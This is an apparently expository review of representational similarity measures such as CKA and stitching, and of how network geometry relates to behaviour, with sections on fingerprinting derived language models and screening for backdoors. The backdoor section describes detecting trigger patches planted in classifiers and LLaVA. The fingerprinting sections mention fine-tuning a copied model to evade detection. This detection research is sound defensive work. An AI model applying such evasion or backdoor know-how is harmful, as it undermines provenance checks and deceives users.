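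A second theorem assumes agreement at a single late layer. If the earlier layers are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, their units must match too. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

Real networks agree only approximately, and the bound for approximate agreement multiplies the error by a constant for each layer it goes back. If the constant were 3, the bound on the squared error would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion over ten layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for standard architectures, so it is unclear whether the bound is tight enough to be useful.

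They find that in transformers, the theory can force a match between hidden units in the feed-forward layers and between attention heads. For the residual stream, it establishes only weak alignment, not a match between coordinates.

### Matching units with a CKA near zero

Even a perfect match between units doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two networks that use the same two units. The first network has M copies of unit 1 and one copy of unit 2, while the second has one copy of unit 1 and M copies of unit 2. Each network divides a unit's outgoing weights among its copies, so both compute the same function, and an invertible linear map relates their hidden layers. If the two units are uncorrelated and vary equally,

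linear CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

This is 0.60 for M = 3, 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100.

The copied units are redundant, so these networks are not minimal. But rescaling ReLU units can change the Gram matrix in the same way without adding units. The stretched copy and the tall copy in the four-point example have two units each, and tripling a coordinate has the same effect on the Gram matrix as storing it nine times. The CKA between them is 0.22, as the formula gives for M = 9.

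Yamins and Nayebi propose two ways to remove this ambiguity. One gives every distinct unit the same weight in the Gram matrix, regardless of how many copies it has or how large its activations are. The other scales each unit to minimise ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the loss under parameter noise. Both methods turn the stretched copy back into a square, but they require the analyst to identify the distinct units first, which is harder in a trained network whose units are only approximately redundant.

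A CKA close to 1 is more informative than a low one. Yamins and Nayebi prove that such a high CKA guarantees that two representations match closely after rotation and scaling, so linear regression between them is accurate. But regression can also be perfect when CKA is almost zero. They therefore expect regression to track behaviour better than CKA or RSA among networks trained well on a hard task, though they leave testing this to future work. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but their models included untrained networks, which the theory doesn't cover.

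### Outputs and decodable information

Two results on how representation relates to function seem to contradict each other because the papers define function differently. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, where function means what the best possible decoder could recover from a representation. Braun and colleagues conclude that representation and function can vary independently, where function means what the network outputs with the readout it has.

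For example, suppose two networks both have the square as their hidden layer, but one outputs the input's coordinates and the other outputs their negatives. An analyst can decode the same quantities equally well from either hidden layer, but the two networks give opposite outputs for every input. The table compares this pair with three others, assuming that each readout recovers the original coordinates as well as it can, except in the network that outputs their negatives.

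| Hidden layers | Linear CKA | Outputs | Linearly decodable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and square, with opposite readouts | 1 | opposite | same |
| Stretched copy, with and without its vertical axis | 0.99 | differ for b and d | vertical coordinate missing from one |
| Square and stretched copy | 0.78 | same | same |
| Stretched copy and tall copy | 0.22 | same | same |

The pairs with the two highest scores are the ones with different outputs.

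Geometry alone does not determine a network's outputs, because they also depend on the readout. If two layers of the same width have equal Gram matrices, one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other, so X₂ = X₁Q for some orthogonal matrix Q. With readouts R₁ and R₂, the two networks' outputs are X₁R₁ and X₁QR₂. These agree on all inputs if R₁ = QR₂, but the Gram matrices contain no information about either readout.

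## How well geometry tracks behaviour in trained models

In theory, two networks can have the same outputs and very different geometry, or the reverse, but training may rarely produce such pairs. ReSi found modest correlations between similarity scores and output differences, and those tests compared networks that differed only in their random seed. Three other studies examine the link between geometry and behaviour in more varied settings: word associations within a single language model, games between two language models, and image classifiers trained to resist attacks.

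### Word associations and hidden states

Psychologists can't observe how a person represents the meanings of words, so they infer it from word associations. If people respond to "dog" and "cat" with many of the same words, the two probably have similar meanings for them. In a language model, researchers can check this inference against the activations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did so for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks:

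- **Forced choice.** The model sees a cue word and 16 other nouns, and picks the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 rounds, every other noun appears once, so the model picks about 626 different words for each cue.
- **Free association.** The model responds to the cue with any five words. It does this 126 times per cue, which gives about 630 responses.

The behavioural similarity between two cues was the cosine between their lists of response counts, with more weight given to responses that were unusually common for each cue. The hidden-state similarity was the cosine between the two nouns' residual-stream activations after subtracting the mean over all nouns. RSA compared these two sets of similarities on 500,000 pairs of nouns. The results are averages over models, layers and four ways of prompting for the hidden states.

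| Similarity table compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice predicted the geometry about twice as well as the better of the two lexical baselines, FastText and BERT, while free association did no better than FastText. Schiekiera and colleagues say that forced choice recovers about 58% of the alignment that the other models' hidden states achieve. That figure is a ratio of correlations, and squaring it to compare variance explained gives about 34%.

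The two tasks produced almost the same number of responses, but the free associations were very repetitive. The about 630 responses to each cue contained only about 22 different words on average, from a total of about 18,600 per model. Most pairs of cues therefore shared few responses, and their behavioural similarity was close to zero whether their meanings were loosely related or unrelated. Forced choice, by contrast, makes the model compare the cue with every other noun, including those distant in meaning.

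Neighbour overlap fits this explanation. Among each word's five nearest neighbours, overlap with the hidden states was 0.20 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, compared with 0.001 expected by chance. With 200 neighbours, overlap rose to 0.29 for forced choice but fell below 0.18 for free association. Free association therefore recovers a word's closest neighbours almost as well as forced choice does, but not the wider arrangement.

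The best-matching layer depended on how the researchers obtained the hidden states. With a prompt that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning, forced-choice similarity matched the geometry best at around 30% of the network's depth. When they averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was weaker and peaked at around 72%. Forced-choice similarity had the same average correlation, 0.46, with hidden states from the forced-choice instructions and from the free-association instructions, so the prompt did not have to match the task.

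### What behaviour adds to other predictors

Much of this agreement could reflect meanings that all language models share rather than anything specific to the model being tested. To separate the two, Schiekiera and colleagues used ridge regression to predict hidden-state similarities between held-out nouns. The baseline predictors were FastText, BERT and the average of the other seven models, which together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and free association by 0.2.

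The reported total with both tasks is 58.7%, a gain of only 1.8 points, so the averages are slightly inconsistent. Either way, a model's own behaviour adds about 2 points once the hidden states of similar models are available. The gain reached 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with activations averaged over sentences. The gain also depended on the choice of origin, since moving the origin changes cosines. When the mean activation was not subtracted first, the average gain from forced choice was 0.4 points.

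Small differences between models can still be enough to tell them apart. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a list of behavioural similarities between one cue and 1,000 other nouns. On new cues, it was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. With only 100 nouns in each list, its accuracy with forced choice was 92.1%.

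This near-perfect accuracy shows that models can be told apart by their forced choices, but not that hidden-state geometry causes the differences. Models could also differ in biases such as favouring words near the start of the list. The study is entirely correlational, and Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering specific activations to see whether the model's choices change as predicted.

### Games between pairs of models

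A second study tested whether the similarity between two language models predicts what happens when they interact. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) used 23 open models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself.

They recorded each model's activations at the last token of about 800 to 1,300 texts, computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results. They did this for four sets of texts: Wikipedia articles (WikiText), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

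Averaging over all combinations of layers makes the score depend partly on how similar a model's own layers are to each other, so a model can score below 1 with itself. The highest score on WikiText was 0.92, for Phi-4 paired with itself. The lowest was 0.11, between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, although models from the same family usually scored higher than unrelated ones. Potter and colleagues found the same overall trends when they used debiased CKA and when they matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, which gives a model a score of 1 with itself.

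One of the eight tasks was to name the best thing about a vacation. Each model first brainstormed alone. It then saw both models' ideas together and wrote its answer. To measure how much the partner had changed the answer, Potter and colleagues compared it with one that the same model had written using only its own ideas. The outcome was the mutual information

I = H(joint answer) − H(joint answer | solo answer),

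where H measures how hard the text is to predict for a third language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If seeing the solo answer makes the joint answer much easier to predict, the two have a lot in common and I is high. A high value therefore means less novelty.

They modelled the outcome for models i and j as

outcome = α + β × CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + noise,

where uᵢ and vⱼ allow each model its own tendency to produce high or low values. For the vacation task, β was 0.132 with WikiText, 0.141 with GSM8K, 0.149 with MATH and 0.113 with TruthfulQA. All four were statistically significant.

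β is the predicted change if CKA rose from 0 to 1, which is more than the observed range. With WikiText, the model predicts mutual information of 0.60 for the least similar pair and 0.71 for the most similar, an increase of about 18%. Two pairs whose CKA differs by 0.1 would differ by about 0.013, or 2%. The effect is therefore consistent but small for most choices between partners.

It was larger in some of the other tasks. This table gives the fitted values at the lowest and highest CKA on WikiText.

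| Task | Outcome | CKA = 0.11 | CKA = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the best thing about a vacation | Mutual information | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Write a story | Mutual information | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Write a fictional biography | Mutual information | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Write a haiku | Mutual information | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| Guess the partner's secret word from a hint | Correct guesses out of 26 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
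| Contribute to a shared pot that grows by 30% | Final money per player | $154 | $197 |
| Claim a share of a dollar, five times | Total per player | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average number, five times | Points out of 500 | 421 | 436 |

Pairs with more similar representations cooperated better in all four games at the bottom of the table. In the writing tasks, they tended to produce fewer distinct answers over ten repeats of the same task, although this trend was not significant for stories. Answer quality, as scored by a separate model, showed no trend.

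### What the controls rule out

Similar models might do better simply because they make the same choices. To test this, Potter and colleagues added the gap between the two models' choices to the regression for the three games with numerical choices. CKA remained a significant predictor in the shared-pot and dollar games, but not in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, where the gap in choices explained the outcome better.

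They did not make this adjustment for the word game or the writing tasks, where it may matter most. In the word game, one model thinks of a word that begins with a given letter, and its partner guesses the word from a hint. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B chose "mystery" for the letter m and guessed it correctly when paired with itself. A model that tends to think of "mystery" will also tend to guess it, even from a poor hint. In the writing tasks, a similar partner probably contributes similar ideas, so the joint answer would differ less from the solo one. In both cases, CKA would predict the outcome because it tracks similarity between the models' outputs.

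The trends remained after controlling for the difference in the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Another analysis controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. CKA was still significant and had the largest coefficient, at 0.060 for cooperation, −0.087 for the number of distinct answers and 0.049 for mutual information.

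In this analysis the predictors run from 0 to 1 and the outcomes are in standard deviations. If the researchers standardised each game separately, a coefficient of 0.060 would be a very small effect, even over the whole range of CKA. If they standardised all the games together, large differences between the games' scoring systems would make the effects look smaller than they are.

CKA between the first third of each model's layers had the strongest association with both cooperation and novelty. Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared understanding of basic word meanings may explain this. It could equally reflect similar training data, which they could not measure directly.

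### Robust classifiers with similar geometry and different predictions

In image classifiers, more similar geometry does not always mean more similar behaviour. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks learn highly similar representations, whatever their architecture. *Revisiting the Relation between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested whether the predictions of such networks also converge.

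The main comparison used seven convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet at several levels of robustness. The level, ε, is the largest change an attack could make to an image during training, and ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 3. The similarity measures, applied to the last layer before the output, were linear CKA, Procrustes similarity, the Jaccard index of ten nearest neighbours, and RTD. On ImageNet, the representations became more similar by all four measures as ε increased, but the networks agreed less often on the predicted class.

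Part of the fall in agreement comes from a fall in accuracy, because less accurate networks have more opportunities to make different mistakes. The ordinary networks classified between 70% and 78% of images correctly, and the most robust ones between 53% and 70%. Klabunde and colleagues calculated the highest agreement each pair's accuracies allowed, and the robust networks were well below it. But as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible agreement, agreement rose with robustness. The results rule out convergence to nearly identical predictions, but whether the networks' behaviour becomes less similar as robustness increases depends on how one adjusts for accuracy.

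The rise in representational similarity did not carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the Jaccard index rose significantly with robustness.

Klabunde and colleagues then split the ImageNet images for each pair of networks at ε = 3 into those on which the two predictions agreed and those on which they disagreed. By CKA, Procrustes and RTD, the two networks' representations were more similar on the images where the predictions disagreed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if differences in geometry caused the disagreements. The Jaccard index was slightly lower on those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour in ten.

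The direction of the first result may be partly an artefact. All three global measures tend to show more similarity when there are fewer inputs, so they would give higher similarity scores for the images with disagreeing predictions if there were fewer of them. That would not explain why the geometry failed to reveal the disagreements.

The four-point example shows how networks with identical representations can behave differently. Suppose two networks both copy their inputs, so their hidden layers are identical. One assigns an input to class 1 if its first coordinate is above 0, and the other if it is above 0.2. They disagree on every input with a first coordinate between 0 and 0.2, even though their CKA on those inputs is exactly 1.

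### Replacing the classifier or the image

If the classifiers cause the disagreement, replacing them should reduce it. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of each robust network and trained a new linear one on its representations, using the same procedure for every network. With the new classifiers, the robust networks agreed with each other more often than they had with their original classifiers, and more often than the ordinary networks had with theirs. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

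This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the representations stayed fixed while the agreement changed. It shows that a linear readout could have produced more consistent predictions from the same geometry. However, the new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust. They also learned from ordinary images instead of the attacked images used to train the original classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge after the earlier layers had settled, but did not test this directly.

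A second experiment tested whether two networks rely on the same visual features. It adjusted the pixels of a photograph from one class until one network represented it almost like a target photograph from another class. The adjusted image contains the features this network needs to recognise the target, but it may lack others that usually occur with them, such as the dark background behind a fish. A second network that relies on different features should represent the adjusted image differently.

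The adjusted images looked almost the same as the starting photographs for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they contained recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. As robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed more often on these images for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and their representations became more similar on all three datasets. Robust networks therefore seem to share more features, even though their predictions on ordinary photographs don't converge.

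### Stitching networks together

Stitching, which joins one network's early layers to another's later layers with a small trained map, is also an intervention. Klabunde and colleagues cite several studies that stitched separately trained networks together with little loss of accuracy. Potter and colleagues note that earlier researchers argued that stitching captures structure that CKA misses, but that it takes much more computation because it needs a trained map for every pair.

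The maps that the analyst allows determine which differences between the layers count. Suppose the receiving network is the stretched copy and its readout recovers both original coordinates. If the analyst allows any linear map, one can turn the square into the stretched copy exactly, so stitching works perfectly even though CKA is 0.78. If the analyst allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which are the linear changes that CKA ignores, the best map loses 20% of the variance in the output. For a ReLU layer, allowing only permutations and positive rescaling of units would match the symmetries of the architecture, and stitching would again work perfectly.

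Stitching also differs from CKA because its result depends on the receiving network's readout. A component that the later layers don't use has no effect, however large it is, while a small component can determine the result if the output depends on it.

That makes stitching more relevant to behaviour, but also easier to pass when there are few outputs. In the original example, the readout computes twice the first coordinate plus the second, and in the stretched copy its weights are ⅔ and 1. With only one output to match, rotating the square and scaling it uniformly is enough to give the correct values of 2, 1, −2 and −1. The four activations that reach the readout still form a square, so they differ from those the receiving network would have produced itself. To detect this, the analyst has to compare the activations as well as the outputs.

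Stitching also doesn't compare the two networks' original outputs, so two squares with opposite readouts would pass the test perfectly.

### Moving a change from one network to another

*Steering* means adding a vector to a layer's activations to change what a network does. Potter and colleagues propose using it in the future to influence cooperation and novelty. Researchers could also use it to test whether two networks with similar geometry respond the same way to corresponding changes.

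If a layer in one network is an exact rotation of a layer in another, so that X₂ = X₁Q, a steering vector v in the first network corresponds to vQ in the second. If the same rotation relates the readouts, the two vectors change the outputs by the same amount. An analyst could use Procrustes alignment to estimate Q from both networks' activations for a shared list of words, then apply it to steering vectors not used in the fit.

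The best rotation between the square and the stretched copy leaves every vector unchanged. Adding (0, 0.5) raises the output by 0.5 in both networks, so the vertical change transfers perfectly. But adding (0.5, 0) raises the output by 1 in the square and by only ⅓ in the stretched copy. A general linear map would triple the horizontal part of the vector and restore the full effect. Good transfer of steering vectors by rotation alone is therefore evidence that two networks scale the relevant directions similarly, but networks may compute the same function even when such transfer fails.

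## Using geometry to identify and screen models

Geometric fingerprints can also identify models. An analyst can use activations alone to try to decide whether one language model derives from another, whether two models belong to the same family, or whether a supplier has hidden something in a model. Each decision converts a similarity score into a yes or no answer, so the most important measure is how often that answer is wrong.

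### Detecting derived language models

Developers often release language models under licences that restrict reuse, and some have presented a fine-tuned copy of another group's model as their own. Comparing the weights can expose a light edit, but pruning the model or reordering its units breaks the correspondence between weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, therefore compare activations:

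1. Give both models the same 200 inputs from TruthfulQA.
2. Record each model's activations at the last token in layer 18.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two sets of activations.
4. Treat a high score as evidence that the suspect derives from the original.

Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.997 with the original, while unrelated models, such as Mistral-7B, averaged 0.22. Fine-tuning barely affected the score, which was still 0.996 for Llemma-7B, a version trained on a further 700 billion tokens. Pruned versions with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters scored between 0.93 and 0.999. Reordering the units left CKA at exactly 1, because the formula does not depend on their order.

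The results for merged models are less convincing. FuseLLM-7B combines the output distributions of three models, and its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues count all three as successful identifications. But the arccosine of CKA obeys the triangle inequality, so the CKA between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA on the same inputs and layers must be between 0.65 and 0.69. Neither model derives from the other, so a score of 0.67 doesn't show that FuseLLM inherited anything from OpenLLaMA. The three scores reported for another merged model, FuseChat-7B, match those of the three 2.7-billion-parameter pruned models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

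### How often unrelated models match

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested REEF on many more unrelated models. They compared 14 original models with 56 candidates from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, REEF flagged every pair, including the unrelated ones. The average CKA was 0.89 for related pairs and 0.73 for unrelated ones.

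A higher cutoff would remove many of these false matches, but not all. Even with debiased CKA, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), from which it does not derive, than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

The chance baseline explains only a small part of the high similarity between unrelated models. In a test on 14 models, debiasing lowered the average CKA for unrelated pairs from 0.72 to 0.65. Tang and colleagues also gave seven models random weights and found an average debiased CKA of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the trained versions. Training therefore adds to the similarity, but much of it exists beforehand, probably because the models share an architecture and receive the same texts.

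The two papers also disagree about pruning, although they tested the same pruned versions of Llama-2-7B.

| Pruned model | CKA, Zhang and colleagues | CKA, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1.3B, with further pretraining | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 1.3B, then instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 2.7B, with further pretraining | 0.97 | 0.67 |
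| 2.7B, then instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last two rows of the right-hand column are hard to reconcile. They imply that instruction tuning changed the 2.7B model so much that its CKA with its previous version was at most 0.70, whereas 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning hardly changed Llama-2-7B. A single dominant component or an extreme input could cause such a jump.

Preprocessing might explain some of the disagreement between the papers. According to *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduced REEF on 34 models, REEF conventionally divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA. This limits the influence of units with very large activations but makes the score depend on the choice of axes. The developer of an RMSNorm model could therefore change the score without changing any output, by absorbing the norm gains into the weights and rotating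 the residual stream.

The same reproduction suggests that REEF works better for ranking candidates than for classifying them with a fixed cutoff. The true source ranked first for 15 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21. The probability that a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one was 0.97 in one version of the test and 0.95 in another. However, a ranking always puts some model first, even if the true source is not among the candidates.

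### Comparing how activations change between layers

Tang and colleagues propose an alternative, TrFP, which measures how each input's activations move through the layers. For every input and layer, it records three numbers:

- the length of the layer's update to the residual stream, divided by the length of the residual stream before the update
- the change in this ratio since the previous layer
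- the distance between the residual stream after the update and its starting point

TrFP normalizes each of its three numbers by subtracting the number's average over the inputs at that layer and dividing by its overall spread. It then compares two models by taking the cosine between their lists of three numbers and averaging it over inputs and layers. If the models differ in depth, it matches layers by relative position. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change them.

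| Method | What it compares | Related pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | activations, by CKA | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | responses to concepts, by CKA | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | changes in attention, by CKA | 100% | 28.6% |
| ICS | combinations of weights that ignore unit order | 93.9% | 100% |
| TrFP | sizes of layer updates | 100% | 100% |

This comparison somewhat favours TrFP because every method uses a cutoff of 0.5, even though their scores have different ranges. TrFP's scores averaged 0.25 for unrelated pairs and 0.89 for related ones, so 0.5 happens to suit it.

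Tang and colleagues also simulated a developer who knows how TrFP works and fine-tunes a copied model to avoid detection. The score fell almost to −1 on the developer's own test inputs but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private inputs, and stronger attacks mainly damaged the model. Secret inputs are therefore an important part of the defence, but REEF's inputs come from a public dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to lower its CKA with the original makes it unusable. However, Davari and colleagues reshaped the CKA maps of image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, so a better attack on REEF may exist.

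### Moving a classifier between collapsed networks

Independently trained networks are hardest to tell apart when their geometry is nearly the same. Late in training, image classifiers can reach *neural collapse*, a state in which the last-layer activations for each class gather near one point and the points for different classes are almost equally far apart. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) tested whether five networks in this state still had individual signatures. The networks all had five hidden layers of 512 units and learned to classify handwritten digits, but each started from a different random seed.

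The test applies one network's classifier head, its final linear layer, to another network's activations. The network that supplies the head is the donor, and the other is the recipient. Procrustes alignment on a shared set of images gives a rotation Q from the donor's centred activations to the recipient's. If the donor's head has weights R and bias b, and the mean activations are μ₁ for the donor and μ₂ for the recipient, then the mapped head has

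weights QᵀR and bias b + μ₁R − μ₂QᵀR.

The mapped head exactly reproduces the donor's original outputs when given the donor's own activations after the same rotation and shift. Its error was about 13% on the recipient's activations for new images.

Truong and Phan made each fingerprint by subtracting each image's mean output from the mapped head's outputs, then averaging the results over the images of each class. This gave a 10 by 10 table, which they scaled to unit length. They built a template for each donor from 1,000 images and compared the templates with fingerprints made from 1,000 other images. In all 20 combinations of donor and recipient, the nearest template belonged to the correct donor. The p-value was 1/120 ≈ 0.0083, the lowest possible with five networks.

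Three controls address simpler explanations:

- **Undetermined rotation.** The activations spanned only about 50 of the 512 dimensions, so the alignment left part of Q arbitrary. Randomising that part did not change the outputs.
- **Effects of the recipient.** Subtracting the average template for each recipient left all 20 identifications correct. An early version of this correction used the fingerprint under test, but fixing the leak only lowered the smallest margin between the correct donor and the next from 0.88 to 0.86.
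- **Accuracy.** Fingerprints made from each class's accuracy identified the donor 25% of the time, as expected by chance with four candidates.

The remaining signal is small. Before the average template was subtracted, the correct donor was typically only 0.006 closer in cosine distance than the next donor. The margins are much larger after subtraction, mostly because it removes what the donors share. If four differences from the average are equally large and add up to zero, the average cosine distance between them is 1.33, however small they are.

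The controls also don't rule out every effect of coordinates, because Procrustes alignment removes rotations but not stretches. Suppose the donors are the square and the stretched copy from the four-point example, and the recipient is another square. The best rotation leaves both heads unchanged. On the recipient's activations, the square's head gives 2, 1, −2 and −1, while the stretched copy's head gives 0.67, 1, −0.67 and −1. The test would distinguish the two donors even though they compute the same function. Neural collapse limits such stretches, but the 13% error shows the match is not exact.

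Each template and its matched fingerprint also use the same mapped head, so the test mainly shows that a fixed head gives similar averages on two sets of images. Truong and Phan claim only that the signatures are detectable. They did not test whether the signatures would persist if a recipient adopted the donor's head and resumed training.

### What marks a family of vision models

A property helps identify a family of models if the family's members share it and other families lack it. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, looked for such properties in 35 image models, all trained on the same dataset, ImageNet-1k. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they used d′ to compare similarity within families with similarity between them.

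| Measure | d′ between families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |
| All seven, fused | 11.84 |

Measures that allow flexible linear maps separated the families least. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that families differ in their geometry and in how individual units respond, but share more of the information that a linear readout can recover. They acknowledge that limitations of the measures could also explain the pattern. Their RSA uses correlation distance, which depends on the choice of axes, so its high score may partly reflect the responses of individual units.

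They combined the measures with similarity network fusion, a method from biology. It turns each measure's scores into a network of models and repeatedly updates each network with the average of the others, passed along the links between nearest neighbours. Links that several measures support become stronger, and isolated links weaken. This reduces the spread within groups, and d′ divides by that spread, so a d′ three times as high doesn't mean the fused score contains three times as much information. A fairer comparison would apply the same smoothing to a single measure.

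The fused scores grouped most self-supervised models together, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, instead grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, two designs that mix features of both architectures. A family signature can therefore come from the training method as well as the architecture, so an analyst can't infer either one from a match without knowing the other.

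### Screening for backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model, such as assigning any image with a certain patch to a chosen class. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who pays two independent suppliers to train models for the same task and then compares the results:

1. Search for a small patch that pushes a model's outputs towards one target and makes CKA between the two models as low as possible on the altered images.
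2. Fine-tune each model on a tenth of the clean training data.
3. Flag a model if the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, since fine-tuning on clean data tends to weaken a real backdoor.

For ResNet-18 image classifiers, the detection rate was 97.5% to 100% and the false-positive rate was 0% to 5%, depending on the attack and dataset. For CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, detection rates in the main tests were 90% to 97.5% or 100%, and false-positive rates were up to 10%. These rates are uncertain because each ResNet-18 test used only 20 clean models. Even with no false positives, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

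CKA alone would not be enough, because without the fine-tuning step the method wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with a theorem that it is proportional to how well two models agree on a task. This is false in general, since the square and the stretched copy have identical outputs but a CKA of 0.78.

The method also assumes that the customer has clean data and that the suppliers don't know how the check works. If both suppliers planted the same backdoor, or used the same poisoned data, the two models might respond to the patch in similar ways, and CKA would not reveal the backdoor.

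### Choosing inputs, layers and thresholds

All these methods depend on settings chosen using known models. In REEF, the gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. In Lie Detector, a backdoor lowered CKA in ResNet-18 by 0.03 in the first block of layers but by 0.45 in the fourth. A poor choice of inputs or layer could therefore hide a real difference.

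The threshold for provenance has to come from a large collection of models known to be unrelated, preferably similar to the suspect model in size, date and training data. Shuffling the inputs can't provide the right threshold, because even unrelated language models have something in common.

Such collections are still small. The 672 unrelated pairs in the test by Tang and colleagues come from seven families, which form 21 pairs of families. Even if these were 21 independent trials, finding no false positives would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 13% for new families. A registry would need a much lower rate. At a rate of 1%, comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. Recognising one of eight known models from its word associations is easier because the correct model is always one of the eight options.

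Even a correct match doesn't show which model was copied from the other. CKA and TrFP give the same score in either order of comparison, so they can't distinguish a copy from its original, or from another model derived from the same source. An investigator needs release dates, training records or saved checkpoints to establish who copied whom.
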